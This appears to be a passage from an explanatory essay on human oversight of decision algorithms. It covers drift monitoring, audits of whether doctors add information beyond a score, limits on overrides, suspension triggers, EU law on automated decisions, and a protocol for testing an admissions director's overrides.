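A clinic can add a separate filter that compares each new photograph with the training data and refers unfamiliar ones to a person, however confident the program is. This could catch the effects of a new camera, but not a change in how often familiar cases lead to a given outcome, as when the police start rearresting more men with the same number of points. To detect that kind of change, the clinic has to check some of the program's confident answers at random. Suppose it sends ten cases a month for laboratory tests. The chance of finding three or more errors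 is about 1 per cent if the program is still right 95 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent if its accuracy has dropped to 60 per cent.

The doctor's ability can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes it stays constant. A doctor who sees only the cases a program hands over might get better at those but lose practice with ordinary moles, and so be less useful if the program fails.

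### Whether the person adds anything

Before building a hybrid system, a hospital would want to know whether its doctors have information that the rule lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the rule's does not answer this, because a doctor can notice something important that the rule misses and still be less accurate overall by weighing the evidence badly.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) suggest comparing patients for whom the rule uses identical recorded facts. If doctors add nothing to those facts, their decisions will be statistically independent of the outcomes among such patients, so swapping the decisions for two of them should be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them.

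Suppose a hospital finds 100 such pairs. In 90 of them, the doctor made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome, so a swap changes nothing. In each of the other ten, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need treatment. If the doctor admitted the right one nine times, that is good evidence of private information, since a coin toss would do at least that well only about 1 per cent of the time.

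Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The doctors had admitted 86 per cent of the patients, although only about 42 per cent needed it by the study's definition. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent of patients, compared with 55 per cent for the doctors, and would have missed only slightly more of those who needed admission. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two. The doctors evidently knew something beyond the nine facts, possibly whether a patient took blood thinners.

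The test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, but in this case it might. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days of going home. Someone already in a hospital bed may be more likely to get a procedure than an identical patient at home, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and that they could see which patients returned. That probably reduces the problem without removing it. The result also doesn't show how much the doctors' knowledge is worth, because their decisions within a pair differed in an informative way in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs.

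Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the test into a method for making predictions. They sort cases into groups within which none of the available algorithms can tell the outcomes apart. In each group, they fit a simple model that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. If the two are unrelated in that group, the judgement gets no weight.

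In one example, eight algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 X-rays for a collapsed lung, and overall the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. For 148 of the images, all eight algorithms gave a positive result. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly ruled out the condition in 18 of the 42 but wrongly ruled it out in 17 of the 106, so letting this radiologist override the algorithms would have produced a net gain of one correct diagnosis. Overrides by the second radiologist would also have produced a net gain of one, and overrides by the third a net loss of nine.

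The first radiologist's opinion would still have been useful as evidence:

| First radiologist's opinion | Patients | Share with a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 113 | 79% |
| Not collapsed | 35 | 49% |
| Both together | 148 | 72% |

Forecasting 79 or 49 per cent depending on the radiologist's opinion, instead of 72 per cent for everyone, lowers the average squared penalty from 0.203 to 0.187. The hospital could give the 35 doubtful patients another scan, which it would have had no reason to do based on the algorithms or the radiologist alone. The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, since the "correct" diagnosis was the majority view of five other radiologists, who may share the first one's habits. Alur and colleagues also assume that conditions stay the same, and if they change, the forecasts of 79 and 49 per cent could be wrong too.

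### Limits on overrides

Many organisations leave the final decision with a person and try to prevent bad overrides by procedure. The evidence on these procedures is thin.

| Limit | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted grounds | Can become a second, untested rule | The US federal policy on sexual offences made risk levels less accurate |
| Written reasons | People can cite facts the score already counts | Discretionary overrides in federal supervision needed reasons and still did slight harm |
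| Approval by a second person | The second person may just agree | Federal supervision required this too |
| A cap on numbers | Too tight once the rule starts to fail | Mathematical models and simulations |
| More freedom for people with good records | Needs many cases with known outcomes | Bail judges' earlier results partly predicted their later ones |

The federal record does not show that requiring reasons and approval for overrides is useless, because there was no comparison group of officers who could override without them. Zalando's filter, unusually, was tested in a randomised trial, with mixed results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested limits on the size of an adjustment, which suit numerical forecasts but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant parole.

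Approval by a second person should work better if that person judges independently. The admissions director overrides 60 per cent of the rule's errors and 5 per cent of its correct decisions, a ratio of 12. If a colleague approves 90 per cent of his correct overrides and 30 per cent of his mistaken ones, together they override 54 per cent of the errors and 1.5 per cent of the correct decisions, and the ratio rises to 36. When the rule is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, their overrides would still add a net total of about 4 errors per 1,000 files, compared with 37 for the director alone. If the colleague hears only the director's side and approves nearly everything, the ratio hardly changes. Showing the colleague the file before the director's reasons would probably help.

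A list of grounds for overriding the rule cannot cover every broken-leg case, so there must be a way to add to it. Giving people freedom to override based on their track record suits a retailer that sees results within weeks better than it suits a court.

### When to suspend the rule

A drift monitor is a regular check for signs that a rule has begun to fail. A suspension trigger is a result at which the organisation stops using the rule. The organisation chooses that result in advance because the people who built the rule can usually find an excuse for one bad month.

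Suppose a rule is normally wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and its owners learn the outcomes of 100 cases each month. Some months will look bad by chance alone. The table compares two triggers.

| Suspend after a month with | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of noticing in the first month if errors double to 20% | Average wait to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more errors | 22% | 81% | 1.2 months |
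| 20 or more errors | 2% | 54% | 1.9 months |

The stricter trigger looks better here unless a few more weeks of errors would be disastrous. But even with the stricter trigger, an organisation that runs separate monitors in ten offices would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm each year. A false alarm is harmful if the fallback is unaided judgement that is worse than the rule. A sensible compromise is to run extra checks after the first alarm and suspend the rule only if they confirm the problem.

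A parole board that waits three years for outcomes needs earlier signs that its score is failing. Monitoring the mix of applicants has limits. A new prison that sent many five-point men would set off an alarm even if the score still worked, and a change in police patrols that made the score less accurate would go unnoticed. The board could also track the override rate. In the earlier example, the director would override 61 files in 1,000 when the rule was wrong in 2 per cent of cases and 160 when it was wrong in 20 per cent, so his office could detect the change from the total number of overrides. A cap on overrides would hide this signal, so an office with a cap should also record the overrides that people wanted to make.

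The plan must also specify who can suspend the rule, what will replace it, and what evidence would justify reinstating it. A rule with no workable replacement will probably stay in use even if monitoring shows that it is failing.

### What the law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

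If a rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations may try to avoid it by adding a clerk who approves every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved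 the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A points score that people wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act, although Article 22 could still cover it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it sets no standard for how often their overrides must be right. This gap worries Ben Green, a legal and policy scholar who examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them, when most research suggests they can't do it reliably. The requirement may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the junior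 official who failed to catch the mistake.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. He thinks no amount of human oversight should make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy.

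Human oversight sometimes works, as it did for the hotline workers in Allegheny County, whose tool Green's survey covers. But those workers could check the county's records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Their success is a reason to ask for those conditions elsewhere, which is close to what Green wants.

A better objection to Green's test is that it could keep out useful rules. He would bar an algorithm from a human decision process without good evidence that it improves people's decisions and that oversight works. Suppose a score is more accurate than officials, but they override it so badly that their decisions are no better than before. The score would fail the test and the agency would go back to unaided judgement, even though following the score more closely would have led to better decisions. Green does not rule out automation altogether, but to see that the score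 should be followed more closely, an agency would need to compare officials alone, officials with the score, and the score alone.

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit may want an official who can listen and has to answer for the decision. A public review held before the scheme began could not have heard that person's case. These are good reasons to keep appeals, but weak reasons to rely on an official to catch errors as they happen. Green's demand for evidence seems right wherever a government presents human oversight as protection against error.

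### A test protocol

A university that wants that kind of evidence about its admissions director should start by recording, for each file, the rule's advice, the director's first answer before seeing that advice, his final decision and his reason for any override. The first answer matters because advice can make people's judgments less accurate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) re-examined an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their release terms. In 36 per cent of predictions, the person's first answer was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the algorithm's answer.

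The university should then compare the director's final decisions with the rule's on the same files, using a measure it chose beforehand. Noti and Chen's experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. They randomly assigned 1,096 online participants to different kinds of advice. One group saw the algorithm's prediction only when a second program estimated that seeing it was likely to help. If a prediction misses by e, the linear score is 1 − e and the quadratic score is 1 − e², which gives large misses more weight relative to small ones.

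| Who predicted | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| People who always saw advice | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| People who saw advice selectively | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | About 0.60 | About 0.80 |

Selective advice beat constant advice on both measures but beat the algorithm only on the linear one, so a university that chose its measure after seeing the results could report whichever winner it preferred. People who received selective advice missed 51 per cent of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42 per cent for people who always saw advice, but they raised far fewer false alarms. The university should report missed violations and false alarms separately.

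The university still can't learn from recorded decisions how rejected applicants would have done, so it should block some overrides at random. It needs to block only those that would reject someone the rule would admit, because when the director admits someone the rule would reject, the university can see how the student does. Suppose it randomly chooses 100 applicants he wanted to reject, admits them, and 35 do badly. He was right in about 35 per cent of such cases, give or take nine points. If a correct override does as much good as a wrong one does harm, he would need to be right more than half the time, so these overrides do net harm. The university should exempt cases with decisive evidence, such as proof of a forged exam result, and count them separately.

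A university should also count files from changed conditions separately. Suppose the rule is wrong in 2 per cent of 900 ordinary files and in 20 per cent of 100 files from schools that have just switched to a new exam. With the director's usual skill, his overrides would produce a net loss of about 33 correct decisions in the first group and a net gain of 8 in the second. A university that saw only the total, a net loss of 25, might forbid overrides for both groups. Large changes are rare, so the university may have to simulate them. It could alter the exam results in some old files, mix those files into a practice set, and count both the altered results the director catches and the genuine ones he distrusts.
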